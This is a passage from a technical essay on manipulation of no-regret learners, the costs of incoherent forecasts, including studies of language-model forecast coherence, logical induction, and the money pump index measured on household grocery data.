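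In 1,500 rounds, the buyer paid $1 for an item worth 50 cents. Braverman and colleagues argue that this looks foolish only to somebody who knows the seller's plan, because the buyer can't tell whether the high price will last. But they also show that he could learn better. When the item was worth 25 cents, he stopped paying at round 8,000. If he had done the same when it was worth 50 cents, he would have finished with $500 from those rounds instead of nothing. They construct a learner that has no regret about failing to copy what it does at lower values. Against that learner, the seller can do no better than charge the best fixed price.

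### Why this is not a money pump

The manipulated learners finish with at least as much as they would have had by refusing to take part, apart from a small amount of regret. In the game, playing Right throughout is like refusing, because Right always gives the learner 0. In the auction, the buyer can refuse by bidding 0. A money pump would keep the learners below what refusing would give them, and their low regret rules this out.

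The seller can overcharge the buyer in the second half of the auction only because it gave him so much in the first half, though somebody who saw only the second half might well think he was the victim of a money pump. If the seller had asked for $1 from the start, the buyer would soon have stopped paying that for an item worth 50 cents. He loses the chance to keep his gains through manipulation, just as the learner in the game loses the 4,500 it could have earned by playing Mid.

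Manipulation doesn't require inconsistent preferences either. The buyer wants the value of the item minus its price. The leader's plan can work even on an expected-utility maximiser, if it believes that the leader picks each move independently with some fixed but unknown probability of Up. Its best policy is then to choose the best reply to the proportion of Up and Down it has seen so far, so it plays Left until about round 5,500 and Right after that, as in the table. Its belief about the leader is wrong, but its preferences satisfy all the axioms. An agent can therefore be immune to money pumps, have zero external regret and still be easy to manipulate.

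### How low swap regret prevents manipulation

Deng and colleagues prove that no leader can manipulate a learner whose swap regret is sublinear in two-player games with finitely many actions.

To see why, we can look at only the rounds in which the learner played Right. The leader played some mixture of Up and Down in those rounds. If the learner has low swap regret, Right must be nearly a best reply to that mixture, because otherwise the learner would have gained a lot by replacing Right with another action in those rounds. Right would therefore have been a reasonable reply if the leader had openly committed to the same mixture, so the leader's average over those rounds can't be much above the Stackelberg value. The same is true of the rounds in which the learner played Left or Mid. The leader's overall average is a weighted average of the three, so it can't be much above the Stackelberg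 value either.

In the example, the leader played Down in all 4,500 rounds in which the learner played Right, but Right is not the best reply to Down. A learner with low swap regret judges Right by the rounds in which it plays Right, so it would soon have switched to Mid, where the leader loses 2 a round.

Low external regret is enough to prevent manipulation when the learner has only two actions. If the commuter can take only the bridge or the tunnel, then besides always taking the same route, the only rule he could regret not following is to take the tunnel whenever he took the bridge and vice versa. Changing only his bridge days amounts to always taking the tunnel, and changing only his tunnel days amounts to always taking the bridge. The gain from swapping is the sum of these two gains, and it can't be large because low external regret means that neither gain can be large. The leader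 also can't manipulate a low-regret learner if every gain for the leader is an equal loss for the learner. Deng and colleagues therefore needed a game with three actions and partly shared interests.

Blum and Mansour found a way to turn any low-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. Hartline describes how it works. The learner runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action, and each copy is responsible for the rounds in which the learner takes its action. Suppose the bridge copy recommends the bridge with probability 90%, and the tunnel copy recommends it with probability 30%. The learner takes the bridge with probability 75%, because consulting the bridge copy 75% of the time and the tunnel copy 25% of the time leads to the bridge with probability

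0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

Each copy then learns from the round's payoffs, scaled by the probability the learner gave to that copy's action. If the bridge copy has low external regret, the learner would have gained little by replacing the bridge with another option on the days it took the bridge.

This protection comes with a weaker regret bound, because each copy has to learn separately. With k actions and payoffs that vary over a range h, Hartline bounds total swap regret over n rounds by 2h√(nk ln k). In the three-action game, that bound is about 726 after 10,000 rounds, compared with about 419 for the external regret of ordinary exponential weights. With 1,000 actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the swap regret bound over the same number of rounds is about 16,600, which is more than the 10,000 the agent could earn in total.

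Even a small amount of swap regret can be valuable to a leader. In another of Hartline's examples, the leader earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and otherwise earns nothing. The learner earns 0.001 if it plays Right and the leader plays Up, and otherwise earns nothing. A rational learner plays Right if there is any chance of Up, so the Stackelberg value is 0. But if the learner tolerates a swap regret of 0.0005 per round, it may keep playing Left while the leader plays Up half the time and Down the other half, and the leader then earns an average of 0.5 per round. By the theorem, this advantage eventually disappears, but that may take a very long time when the learner's stakes are this small.

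Low swap regret is also necessary to prevent a leader from earning much more than the Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that if a learner's swap regret can reach R, a leader can earn at least R/2 more than that value over the whole run in some game. The leader may need up to 2^N actions when the learner has N.

### Hidden information and several learners

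The theorem doesn't carry over directly to games in which players have private information or make several moves in a row. A buyer who knows the value of an item before he bids has a plan that gives a bid for each value. Suppose he bids high half the time, whether the value is high or low. He may be alternating between "always bid high" and "always bid low", or between "bid high only when the value is high" and "bid high only when the value is low". Both descriptions fit his average behaviour, so it isn't clear what it would mean to replace one of his plans with another whenever he used it.

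*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) introduces profile swap regret, one of several definitions of swap regret proposed for such games. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues take the average record of how the two players' strategies coincided, consider every way of dividing it into pairs of strategies, and use the division that gives the learner the least regret. They prove that a learner is safe from manipulation in these two-player games exactly when its profile swap regret is sublinear. An efficient algorithm can keep profile swap regret low, even though calculating a learner's profile swap regret after a game is computationally intractable in general.

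With more than one learner, low swap regret no longer guarantees safety, even in simple games. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two learners. In every round, the leader and both learners each pick 0 or 1. Each learner wants to match the leader, and the leader wants the learners to differ from each other. Both learners use exponential weights with Blum and Mansour's method, so both have low swap regret.

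If the leader alternates between 0 and 1, neither number ever gets far ahead, so both learners keep choosing almost at random and differ about half the time. If the leader instead tosses a fair coin every round, one number will usually get somewhat ahead by chance. Both learners will then lean towards it and differ less often. They will differ even less if the leader favours one number. Alternating is therefore better for the leader than choosing with the same probabilities every round.

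Collina and colleagues use a slightly different sense of manipulation. They compare the leader's earnings with the most it could earn by repeating one strategy against the same learners, rather than with the Stackelberg value. Their proof guarantees a lasting advantage of only about 0.00001 a round, though the true advantage may be larger.

The learners could avoid the problem by sharing random numbers that the leader can't see, which would let them act like a single player. Competing firms may be unwilling or unable to do that. Collina and colleagues also design algorithms that protect the learners without shared random numbers, as long as all of them take part. In every round, these algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. No fast general method for this is known, and Collina and colleagues prove that fast algorithms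 for protecting several learners in every game would provide one, at least for approximate equilibria between two players. Fast algorithms of this kind are therefore unlikely to exist.

### How the learning rule affects small losses

When one player's gain is the other's loss, the leader's long-run average payoff can't exceed the value of the game, but the leader can still turn some of the learner's regret into extra total payoff. In *On the Exploitability of FTRL Dynamics*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) study how much, for a family of algorithms that choose probabilities by weighing past payoffs against a penalty, called a regulariser, for concentrating on too few actions. A regulariser based on entropy gives exponential weights, and a quadratic one gives online gradient descent.

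A leader who never changes strategy profits until the learner abandons its inferior actions, as happened with the agent that lost 119 to three useless trades. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that this profit rises with the number of inferior actions and falls as the learning rate goes up. But a higher learning rate may increase the learner's losses to a leader who alternates between strategies to keep it moving back and forth. In randomly generated games, the leader's profit from alternating very probably grows at least in proportion to the learning rate times the number of rounds.

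The regulariser affects how quickly a steady leader collects its profit. With the quadratic penalty, the learner stops playing an inferior action after a limited time, and the leader can then gain nothing more. With the entropy penalty, the learner always plays the action with some small probability, so the last part of the profit may take much longer to collect. These profits are within the learner's regret, so they become negligible per round in a long run, unlike the 0.9 a round in the three-action game.

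### When it pays to be manipulable

A leader can earn more without the learner earning less. In the three-action game, the leader could have settled for the Stackelberg value by tossing a coin between Up and Down. The learner would then have earned 0 from its best reply, the same as it earned when the leader manipulated it.

Collina and colleagues value protection from manipulation partly because it simplifies the learners' problem. If a leader can't gain by changing its strategy, the learners face a steady opponent and don't have to guess its plans. But they may or may not earn more as a result. Braverman and colleagues ask whether a buyer might benefit from learning in an exploitable way, because the seller's attempt to exploit the buyer could leave both better off. They don't answer the question, but a small change to one of their examples shows that the buyer can benefit.

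Suppose a mean-based buyer never bids more than the item is worth to him. The seller can't lure him with free samples at a bid of $1, but it can lower its minimum price over time. A bid of 50 cents always buys the item for 50 cents, while a bid of 25 cents buys it for 25 cents, but only after the first third of the rounds. When the item is worth 50 cents, the buyer pays 50 cents in the first third and 25 cents afterwards. When it is worth $1, he keeps paying 50 cents until the end, because the lower bid earned him nothing in the first third and its total gain doesn't catch up with the higher bid's until the last round. With the original values, the seller earns $3,500 over 12,000 rounds, compared with $3,000 from a fixed price.

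Now suppose the item is worth 25 cents in 49% of rounds, 50 cents in 25% and $1 in 26%. The best fixed price is $1, which earns the seller 26 cents a round. A buyer who can't be manipulated will face that price, buy only when the item is worth $1 to him, and gain nothing. Against the mean-based buyer, the seller does best to use the falling minimum price, which earns the seller about 29.5 cents a round and leaves the buyer with a gain of about 17 cents.

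The buyer and seller both gain because the item sells more often. It goes unsold in 74% of rounds at a fixed price of $1, but in only about 16% with the falling minimum price. However, the buyer's share depends on his refusing to bid above the item's value. If he were willing to do that, the seller could go back to free samples and take almost everything.

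## Beliefs: how incoherent probabilities add to a forecaster's losses

A forecaster says there is a 60% chance that the bridge will be open tomorrow and a 60% chance that it will be closed. A bookmaker can sell her a $1 ticket on each outcome for 60 cents apiece, a Dutch book that loses her 20 cents whether the bridge is open or closed. Her forecasts will also score worse than they need to, even if nobody bets with her. In forecasting, one equation covers both exploitability and performance, and it shows how much of a forecaster's loss comes from incoherence.

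### Squared error and the nearest coherent forecast

The standard score for such forecasts is squared error, also known as the Brier score. We take the difference between each quoted probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then square the differences and add them up. Lower scores are better. If the bridge opens, her quotes of 0.6 and 0.6 score 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If it stays closed, they score 0.6² + 0.4², which is also 0.52. Quotes of 0.5 and 0.5 would have scored 0.50 in both cases, which is 0.02 lower.

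A forecast is coherent if all its numbers could come from a single assignment of probabilities to the possible states of the world. For an event and its opposite, the coherent forecasts are the pairs that add up to 1. On a graph with one probability on each axis, these pairs form a straight line. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and its projection, the nearest point on the line, is (0.5, 0.5).

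Write q for the quoted forecast, c for the nearest coherent forecast and p for the true probabilities, and write |q − p|² for the sum of the squared differences between q and p. Then

|q − p|² ≥ |q − c|² + |c − p|².

The left side is the forecaster's error. The first term on the right is the squared distance from her forecast to the nearest coherent one, and the second is the error of that coherent forecast. Moving to the coherent forecast therefore reduces her error by at least the squared distance between the two.

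Suppose the bridge really has a 70% chance of opening:

| Quotes for open and closed | Squared distance from coherence | Remaining error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 and 0.35 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |

Incoherence accounts for a fifth of the error in the first row. The forecaster in the third row is perfectly coherent and has by far the largest error, because she is wrong about the bridge. The one in the last row can lose 10 cents to a bookmaker, but her forecasts are much better than either of the coherent ones. (Her average score against actual results would be 0.42 higher than the error in the table, as would everyone else's, because nobody can predict a 70% chance perfectly.)

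The inequality holds because any mixture of two coherent forecasts is also coherent. The lines from c to q and from c to p meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a small step from c towards p would give a coherent forecast closer to q, so c would not be the nearest one. By Pythagoras' theorem, the two sides of the inequality are equal when the angle is exactly 90 degrees, and the left side is larger when the angle is wider.

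*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) proves the result for true probabilities. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a 2009 theorem by Predd and colleagues to show that the improvement also holds in every possible world. This follows from the same geometry, because the outcomes in any world, written as zeros and ones, form a coherent forecast that can replace p.

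The improvement can exceed the squared distance. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance, wind 80%, and both together 50%, although both together can't be likelier than rain alone. The nearest coherent forecast is 40%, 80% and 40%, which is a squared distance of 0.02 away. If the true chances are 60%, 80% and 50%, projection cuts the squared error from 0.09 to 0.05, a reduction of 0.04, which is twice the guaranteed minimum.

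Mild incoherence may be easy for a bookmaker to exploit and still have almost no effect on a forecaster's score. If the forecaster's probabilities for m mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility add up to 1 + e, a bookmaker can sell the forecaster a ticket on each outcome at those prices, with the winning ticket paying $1, and make e dollars whatever happens. The squared distance from coherence is usually only e²/m. With two outcomes and a total of 1.20, the profit is 20 cents and the squared distance is 0.02. With a total of 1.02, they are 2 cents and 0.0002.

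Projection improves the forecast as a whole but can make an individual probability worse. In the bridge example, it moves the forecast for "open" from 0.6 to 0.5, further from the true 0.7. If the commuter takes the bridge only when this forecast is above 0.55, projection makes him choose the wrong route.

The result also depends on correctly specifying how the questions are related. Suppose three candidates have chances of 40%, 40% and 20%, and somebody projects accurate quotes for the first two as though one of them had to win. Both quotes rise to 50%, and their total squared error relative to the true chances rises from 0 to 0.02.

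### Forecasts that combine several language models

In a preprint, Kotawala tests how often a system's probabilities are incoherent when it sends related questions to different language models. One model may give an event 60% and its opposite 40%, while another gives them 40% and 60%. Each model is coherent, but a system that takes the event's probability from the first and its opposite's from the second gets 60% for both. Averaging the models' whole forecasts would give 50% for each and always preserve coherence, but every model would have to answer every question.

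The study uses 469 groups of related questions. Most come from a set that Paleka and colleagues built in 2025 to check whether language models' forecasts are consistent. Each of these groups contains an event and its opposite, two events and their conjunction ("both happen"), or two events and their disjunction ("at least one happens"). The remaining groups come from the prediction market Polymarket. Each is a partition, a list of outcomes of which exactly one must occur.

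Kotawala made the answers of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B coherent within each group of questions, then randomly chose which model's answer to use for each question. Four draws per group gave 1,876 combined forecasts, in which any incoherence could come only from mixing the models' answers. Incoherence appeared in 94% of partitions, 66% of negations, 43% of disjunctions and 33% of conjunctions.

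In one partition from a smaller test, four models each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the largest US AI startup IPO of 2026. Their estimates added up to 2.50, so a bookmaker could have sold the system four tickets, each paying $1 if its sector won, for a total of $2.50. The distance from coherence was about 0.75, half of the 1.50 by which the estimates exceeded 1.

After projection, squared error fell for negations, conjunctions and partitions. It rose slightly for disjunctions, possibly by chance. Kotawala blames the rise on a few disjunctions whose recorded results contradict the logical relation, as in the election example.

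Kotawala also measured the effect on a bettor who divides a stake among the answers in proportion to the quotes. Over 1,770 bets, projection raised the logarithm of the bettor's payoff by an average of 0.115 nats (units of the natural logarithm), equivalent to about 12% more money per bet. But on the bets with a single winning answer, the gain was only 0.006 nats when the bettor used a rule that made the quotes coherent first, which could be due to chance.

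The larger figure reflects more than the loss from incoherence. For a partition, dividing the stake in proportion to the quotes produces shares that add up to 1, so the bettor never faces a sure loss. Projection subtracts the same amount from each quote, which shifts money towards the favourite. Suppose four quotes are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Proportional division puts 36% of the stake on the favourite and 20% on each of the last two. Projection puts 52.5% on the favourite and 12.5% on each of the last two, so the bettor does better if the favourite wins and worse if one of the last two does. Part of the gain may therefore show only that larger bets on the favourites did better in these data.

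The gains came entirely from the more incoherent half of the forecasts, and mostly from the top quarter:

| Distance from coherence | Cut in squared error | Gain in nats per bet |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom half (up to 0.004) | 0 | 0 |
| Third quarter (0.004 to 0.154) | 0.012 | 0.123 |
| Top quarter (0.154 to 0.545) | 0.054 | 0.221 |

Kotawala repeated the partition test with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning mode off. The combined forecasts were incoherent in 97.8% of cases, but the average distance from coherence fell from 0.118 to 0.072. With four outcomes, a distance of 0.072 means the probabilities add up to about 1.14 or 0.86, and the squared distance is about 0.005. A coherent forecaster who is wrong by 10 percentage points on two of the outcomes has a squared error of 0.02, about four times as much.

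Better communication between the models can reduce this incoherence. In a test on 20 partitions, the average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298 when Kotawala told each model the full list of outcomes, the other models' quotes, and the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1. In another test, a reasoning model that could question the others repeatedly before submitting a forecast left no incoherence in any of 200 trials, using nearly seven calls per outcome. Projection also removes the incoherence and needs only one call per outcome, but somebody must first tell the system how the questions are related.

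### How much a bookmaker can take

A bookmaker who sells twice as many tickets makes twice the profit, so a measure of exploitability needs a limit on the bets. Dragonevskiy limits the total number of tickets to one, which the bookmaker can divide among several claims. Against quotes of 0.6 and 0.6, he can sell half a ticket on each, collect 60 cents and pay out 50, for a sure profit of 10 cents. By a known theorem, the largest sure profit always equals the smallest d for which some coherent forecast is within d of every quote. Here d is 0.1, because the nearest coherent forecast is 0.5 and 0.5.

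Checking a large set of claims for full coherence is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. Dragonevskiy therefore considers bookmakers who can combine only a few related claims at a time, and proposes that a language model "understands" a vocabulary to the extent that these bookmakers can't exploit the model. "Understands" is too strong a word, because a forecaster who quotes 0.1 and 0.9 for the bridge would count as understanding it perfectly.

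Before testing four small language models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters), Dragonevskiy committed to treating a median profit below 0.05 as negligible. All four models fell below that threshold, with medians between 0 and 0.024. In a later, unplanned analysis, the same models often gave different probabilities for the same claim in Russian and in English. Bets across the two languages made average sure profits of 0.02 to 0.15 per ticket.

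Training a model to predict text can produce this difference between formats. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. The first writes 80% of her text in English, and the second writes 80% of his in Russian. The best predictor of this text affirms the claim with probability 0.8 in English and 0.2 in Russian. A bookmaker can buy a ticket on the claim for 20 cents in Russian and sell one for 80 cents in English, keeping 60 cents whether or not the claim is true.

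This predictor has no regret at the task it was trained on. Each of its two answers correctly predicts what somebody writing in that language would say, and the predictor is exploitable only if we treat the answers as prices for the same claim. Dragonevskiy accepts this and argues that the problem comes from the difference between predicting text and answering questions, since a user's choice of language is no evidence about the claim.

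A model can also be hard to exploit and still forecast poorly. The largest model gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere, and such answers are coherent if they are consistent with one another, even when they are wrong. When Dragonevskiy trained the smallest model both to resist exploitation and to answer factual questions, it lost much of its ability to reason from facts to conclusions in two of the four runs. The model could avoid losing to the bookmaker by giving every claim a probability of 0.5, or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

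In another experiment, Dragonevskiy also penalised squared error on claims whose truth was known. Over ten runs, the median profit from betting on a claim and its negation fell from 0.237 to 0.0015. The model answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for a version trained on the factual questions alone.

### Coherence over time

A forecast can also conflict with the forecasts the same person expects to make later. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calls a forecaster coherent if her current prediction equals the average of the predictions she expects to make after seeing new data. Suppose she gives rain on Saturday a 50% chance, but thinks tomorrow's data are equally likely to leave her forecast at 50% or raise it to 70%. Those two forecasts average 60%, so she isn't coherent.

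A bookmaker can exploit her with three trades, each at a price she considers fair:

- Today he sells her, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if Saturday is dry.
- Today he also pays her 40 cents for a promise that tomorrow she will pay him whatever she then considers such a ticket worth. She expects this to be 40 cents, the average of 50 and 30.
- Tomorrow he buys a dry-weather ticket from her at her new price.

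Tomorrow's payment under the promise cancels the price of the last ticket, and on Saturday the two tickets cancel each other, so she loses 10 cents whatever the weather. If she started with $1.10, she has $1 left, which is exactly what she might have to pay out on the ticket she sells, so the bookmaker couldn't have made the trades any bigger.

Reason and colleagues prove that this is the best he can do under such a limit. If D is the largest difference between the probabilities her current and expected future forecasts give any event, he can take at most a fraction D / (1 + D) of her wealth. Here D is 0.1, so he can take at most about 9%.

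This kind of incoherence can affect decisions even if nobody bets. For example, a model may choose which data to collect next by estimating how much each option would reduce its uncertainty. One standard formula for this starts from the uncertainty in the model's current prediction, and another starts from the uncertainty in the average of its expected future predictions. The two formulas always agree for a coherent model.

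In one experiment, an approximate model that used the first formula collected worse data than random selection would have. When it used the second formula, it did nearly as well as an exact Bayesian model. The two runs used the same model, so the difference came from incoherence. The loss was much larger than one would guess from a small mismatch between forecasts, because the mismatch distorted the model's estimates of which data were useful.

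Reason and colleagues compared eight approximate models on 1,000 artificial problems. The more incoherent models generally had more distorted estimates of which data were worth collecting. When the distortion changed a choice, however, the size of the loss depended on the model's accuracy and was uncorrelated with its incoherence. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, yet the formulas disagreed on 80% of one model's decisions and 26% of the other's, and each disagreement led to a loss about nine times as large for the first model.

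Accurate models can also be incoherent. Versions of the model TabPFN made the best predictions on seven of eight real datasets. On the five classification datasets, its incoherence was at least ten times that of a nearly coherent but generally less accurate rival. Reason and colleagues conclude that a measure of incoherence can indicate a problem but can't replace testing the model's predictions on new data. Their experiments did not include language models.

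### Logical induction

The Dutch book standard is very demanding for mathematical claims. A coherent reasoner must give probability 1 to every theorem, including those that would take centuries to prove. Someone who assigns a 10% chance that the trillionth digit of π is 7 is incoherent, because the digit is mathematically determined, but she could hardly do better without a long calculation.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a weaker standard, called logical induction. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, and anyone may buy or sell shares at the reasoner's current price. The reasoner revises its prices every day as it thinks. Roughly, it meets the standard if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

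The standard permits finite losses. If a trader notices a pattern in the digits of π and earns 50 cents a day for 20 days before the prices adjust, the reasoner loses $10 but may still meet the standard. The standard sets no fixed limit on the size of a finite loss or on how long the reasoner may take to learn. But the reasoner fails if a trader earns even 1 cent a day from it forever.

Logical induction is thus more lenient than immunity to Dutch books, which forbids even one sure loss, but in one respect it is stricter than sublinear regret. A reasoner that lost $1 to an efficient trader on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, as the commuter did in his garage, would not qualify as a logical inductor, because its total loss grows without limit.

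### Do trades matter if nobody can make them?

Abram Demski relies heavily on this way of thinking in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, an online essay about how an agent should predict the results of its own actions. He argues that an agent's estimate of what would happen if it took an action should match its expectation conditional on taking it, because otherwise he could construct a Dutch book against the agent.

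In the discussion that followed, a critic asked why such exploitability matters if the environment never allows the trades. On this view, good beliefs are only a means to good results, so standards for beliefs should come from standards for action. The critic was apparently Vanessa Kosoy, since Demski calls infra-Bayesianism the critic's theory and, according to the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy developed it with Alex Appel.

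Demski concedes that this is a weakness and would welcome a formal link to more practical standards. But he thinks Dutch book arguments deserve some trust because they keep leading to principles that are attractive for other reasons. They also allow for people who change their minds without new evidence. Someone may sleep on a question and wake up with a firmer view without being able to name anything she has learned. A strict Bayesian account doesn't naturally allow for this, but logical induction allows any change that traders can't exploit without limit.

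Kosoy is not convinced that human values require such a theory, and would rather start with a regret bound. She says she would change her mind if a theory kept all the advantages of infra-Bayesianism and applied to more kinds of goals, but she doesn't think logical induction does this. Demski agrees that it doesn't, though he suspects some broader theory includes both.

The projection result partly answers Kosoy's question. Incoherence worsens a forecaster's squared-error score even if she never meets a bookmaker. But most agents care about something other than squared error, and the example of the commuter with the 55% threshold shows that more coherent probabilities can lead to a worse decision.

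Demski's essay describes a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent gains 10 if it crosses a bridge safely, gets 0 if it stays where it is, and loses 10 if a troll blows up the bridge. Some agents fully accept whatever they can prove and judge an action by what they would expect on learning that they had taken it. Such an agent can prove that crossing is bad, so it never crosses, though it seems that it could have crossed safely. An agent whose beliefs follow logic more loosely may avoid this conclusion, but anyone can easily win money from it by betting on provable claims. Demski hopes to avoid choosing between these two kinds of agent with a better theory of hypothetical actions, which he has not worked out in detail.

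### How a market of bettors can limit regret

In a simple market, a limit on bettors' profits is also a limit on the forecaster's regret. Suppose two bettors start with $50 each. One always puts the chance of rain at 90%, and the other at 50%. Each day, both bettors divide all their money between rain and dry weather according to their own probabilities, then share the $100 in proportion to how much each bet on the actual result. The forecaster announces the average of their probabilities, weighted by their money, which is 70% on the first day.

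If it rains, the first bettor, who placed $45 of the $70 bet on rain, ends up with about $64 and the other with about $36. Each bettor's wealth is multiplied by the probability he gave to the actual weather, divided by the probability the forecaster gave. The next day's forecast will therefore lean more towards the first bettor's view.

The market holds only $100, so neither bettor can more than double his money. After any number of days, the product of the probabilities that either bettor gave to what actually happened is therefore at most twice the forecaster's product. If we score each forecast by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the forecaster's regret, which is how much worse its total score is than the better bettor's, is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. With 1,000 bettors, the limit would be about 6.9.

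Good predictions don't guarantee good decisions, however. The investor who never tried the better fund predicted the results of her own choices accurately. An agent also needs a reason to explore, and it may face an environment that none of its hypotheses fully describes.

Infra-Bayesianism addresses this last problem by allowing hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. For example, a hypothesis might be that the bridge has at least a 60% chance of being clear on even-numbered days, with no prediction for odd days. It corresponds to a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set. If the hypothesis is true, a commuter who takes the bridge on even days can expect to be on time on at least 60% of them, whatever happens on odd days. A regret bound then requires the agent to do nearly as well in the long run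 as this worst case allows, even though it doesn't know at the start which hypothesis is true.

In 2025 Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds of this kind for a wide class of problems. They extended Foster and colleagues' general theory of regret, which measures how hard it is for an agent to learn about its environment while still earning good payoffs. Their bounds are slightly looser than those of the original theory.

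The algorithm behind the upper bound forms its beliefs much as a logical inductor does, using a market of bettors, most of which represent hypotheses about the environment. A bettor tends to gain wealth when it gave the observed result a higher probability than the market did. Another bettor, a pessimist, gains wealth when the agent's reward is lower than the market's prediction. The agent then chooses actions by balancing how good they look in the worst case against what it could learn from them.

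These bettors exist only inside the algorithm, and the regret bound concerns rewards that the agent actually receives. The result gives Demski some of the practical connection he wanted and meets Kosoy's demand that a theory of beliefs should help an agent do well. The proof covers only one algorithm, which also explores, so it does not show that every reasoner who resists exploitation will have low regret. Appel and Kosoy add that a fuller account of uncertainty about mathematics would have to include an agent's reasoning about its own thinking.

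## Tests of people and language models: does inconsistency cost performance?

A shopper buys one basket of groceries a month for three months. The table gives what each basket would have cost her at each month's prices:

| Prices in | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | $11 (bought) | $8 | $15 |
| Month 2 | $7 | $9 (bought) | $8 |
| Month 3 | $12 | $13 | $15 (bought) |

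In month 1, a shopper paid $11 for basket 1 when she could have had basket 2 for $8, so she apparently prefers basket 1. In month 2, she paid $9 for basket 2 when basket 1 cost only $7, so she apparently prefers basket 2. If she always prefers more of a good to less, no utility function fits both purchases.

A trader could profit by doing the opposite. He buys basket 2 at month 1 prices and basket 1 at month 2 prices, which costs him $15. If he sells her each basket for what she paid, he collects $20 and keeps $5. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, divide this profit by her spending to get the money pump index, which here is 5/20, or 25%. In general, for a circle of purchases,

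index = 1 − (cost of moving each basket one step round the circle) / (what she paid).

The example comes from Kader's *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026). It contains two more circles. Baskets 2 and 3 form one, with an index of 12.5%, and all three baskets form the other, with an index of 1 − (8 + 8 + 12)/35 = 20%. The average index of the three circles is about 19%.

Dividing by spending keeps larger trades from inflating the figure, just as limiting a bookmaker's tickets does. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) searches for Dutch books in the probabilities of language-model agents. It sets no such limit and records only whether a Dutch book exists.

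The shopper can lose the $5 even without the trader, whom Echenique and colleagues call a fictional character. She could have bought the same two baskets for $15 by buying each in the other month. The index therefore works like regret, comparing what she spent with what the same baskets would have cost in a different order. This comparison assumes that she doesn't mind when she gets each basket, and she could have saved the money only if she had known the later prices.

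### Supermarket receipts

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the checkout records of 494 households, who bought food at four stores in a large Midwestern US city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped each household's purchases into 26 four-week periods and looked for circles of up to four periods. About 80% of the households (396) contradicted themselves at least once. But the average index was only about 6%, or $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213. Households averaged about three contradictory pairs of periods out of a possible 325.

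Some of these contradictions may come from errors in the data, because the records gave shelf prices and some households paid less by using coupons. Echenique and colleagues calculated how large an index such errors could produce in a household that did maximise utility, and none of the observed indexes was too large to be explained this way. Their test was deliberately lenient, but even when they assumed errors only a fifth as large, it rejected this explanation for only about 5% of the violations.

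They also simulated shoppers who divided the same budgets among the goods at random. On average, three or four of the 494 simulated households contradicted themselves, far fewer than in the real data. This can happen because somebody who spends a random share of her budget on coffee will tend to buy less coffee when its price rises, much as a utility maximiser would. A simple count of contradictions is therefore a poor guide to how carefully people choose.

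The size of a contradiction also depends on how we measure it. Afriat's efficiency index, an older measure, is the smallest share of the shopper's budget that we would have to ignore for the contradiction to disappear. She could have saved 27% in month 1 and 22% in month 2 by buying the other basket. Ignoring 22% of her budget removes the second revealed preference, and with it the contradiction, so her waste by Afriat's measure is 22%. In the supermarket data, waste averaged under 3% by this measure and 6% by the money pump index. Echenique and colleagues also construct purchases for which the money pump index is close to 100% but Afriat's measure shows no waste.

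With 26 periods there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible circles, too many to check. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed, in a comment with the same title as the 2011 article, that computing the exact average is intractable for large datasets. Kader estimates the average by putting the periods in random order many times. Each order yields 625 circles from which all the others can be built, and Kader gives more weight to circles that turn up less often. For the 396 households, the estimates closely matched those based on short circles.

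### Do inconsistent households do worse?

The money pump index was higher for older, poorer, less educated and smaller households. Echenique and colleagues add that a 2011 draft by Choi and others reported some of the same patterns in a large field experiment, using Afriat's index. Both findings are correlations, since even the experimenters didn't assign participants their education or income. Poverty might make people less consistent, inconsistency might make them poorer, or something else might cause both.

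The losses the index measures are too small to explain much poverty. At $213 a month, a contradictory pair of months with an index of 6% costs about $26, and three such pairs cost about $77 over two years. If inconsistency keeps people poor, it must do so through larger decisions, such as borrowing or choosing a job.

A household's purchases may be inconsistent even if each person in it is consistent. If two people with different but consistent tastes take turns shopping, their combined receipts can contradict each other after even a small change in prices. A single person's tastes might also change with the seasons. Echenique and colleagues tested this with ice cream. If people wanted it more in summer, comparing summer with winter should have given unusually high indexes, but the average was 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for winter and spring. They admit that shops may lower prices when demand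 is high, which could hide seasonal changes in taste.

### Language models' choices between pairs of options

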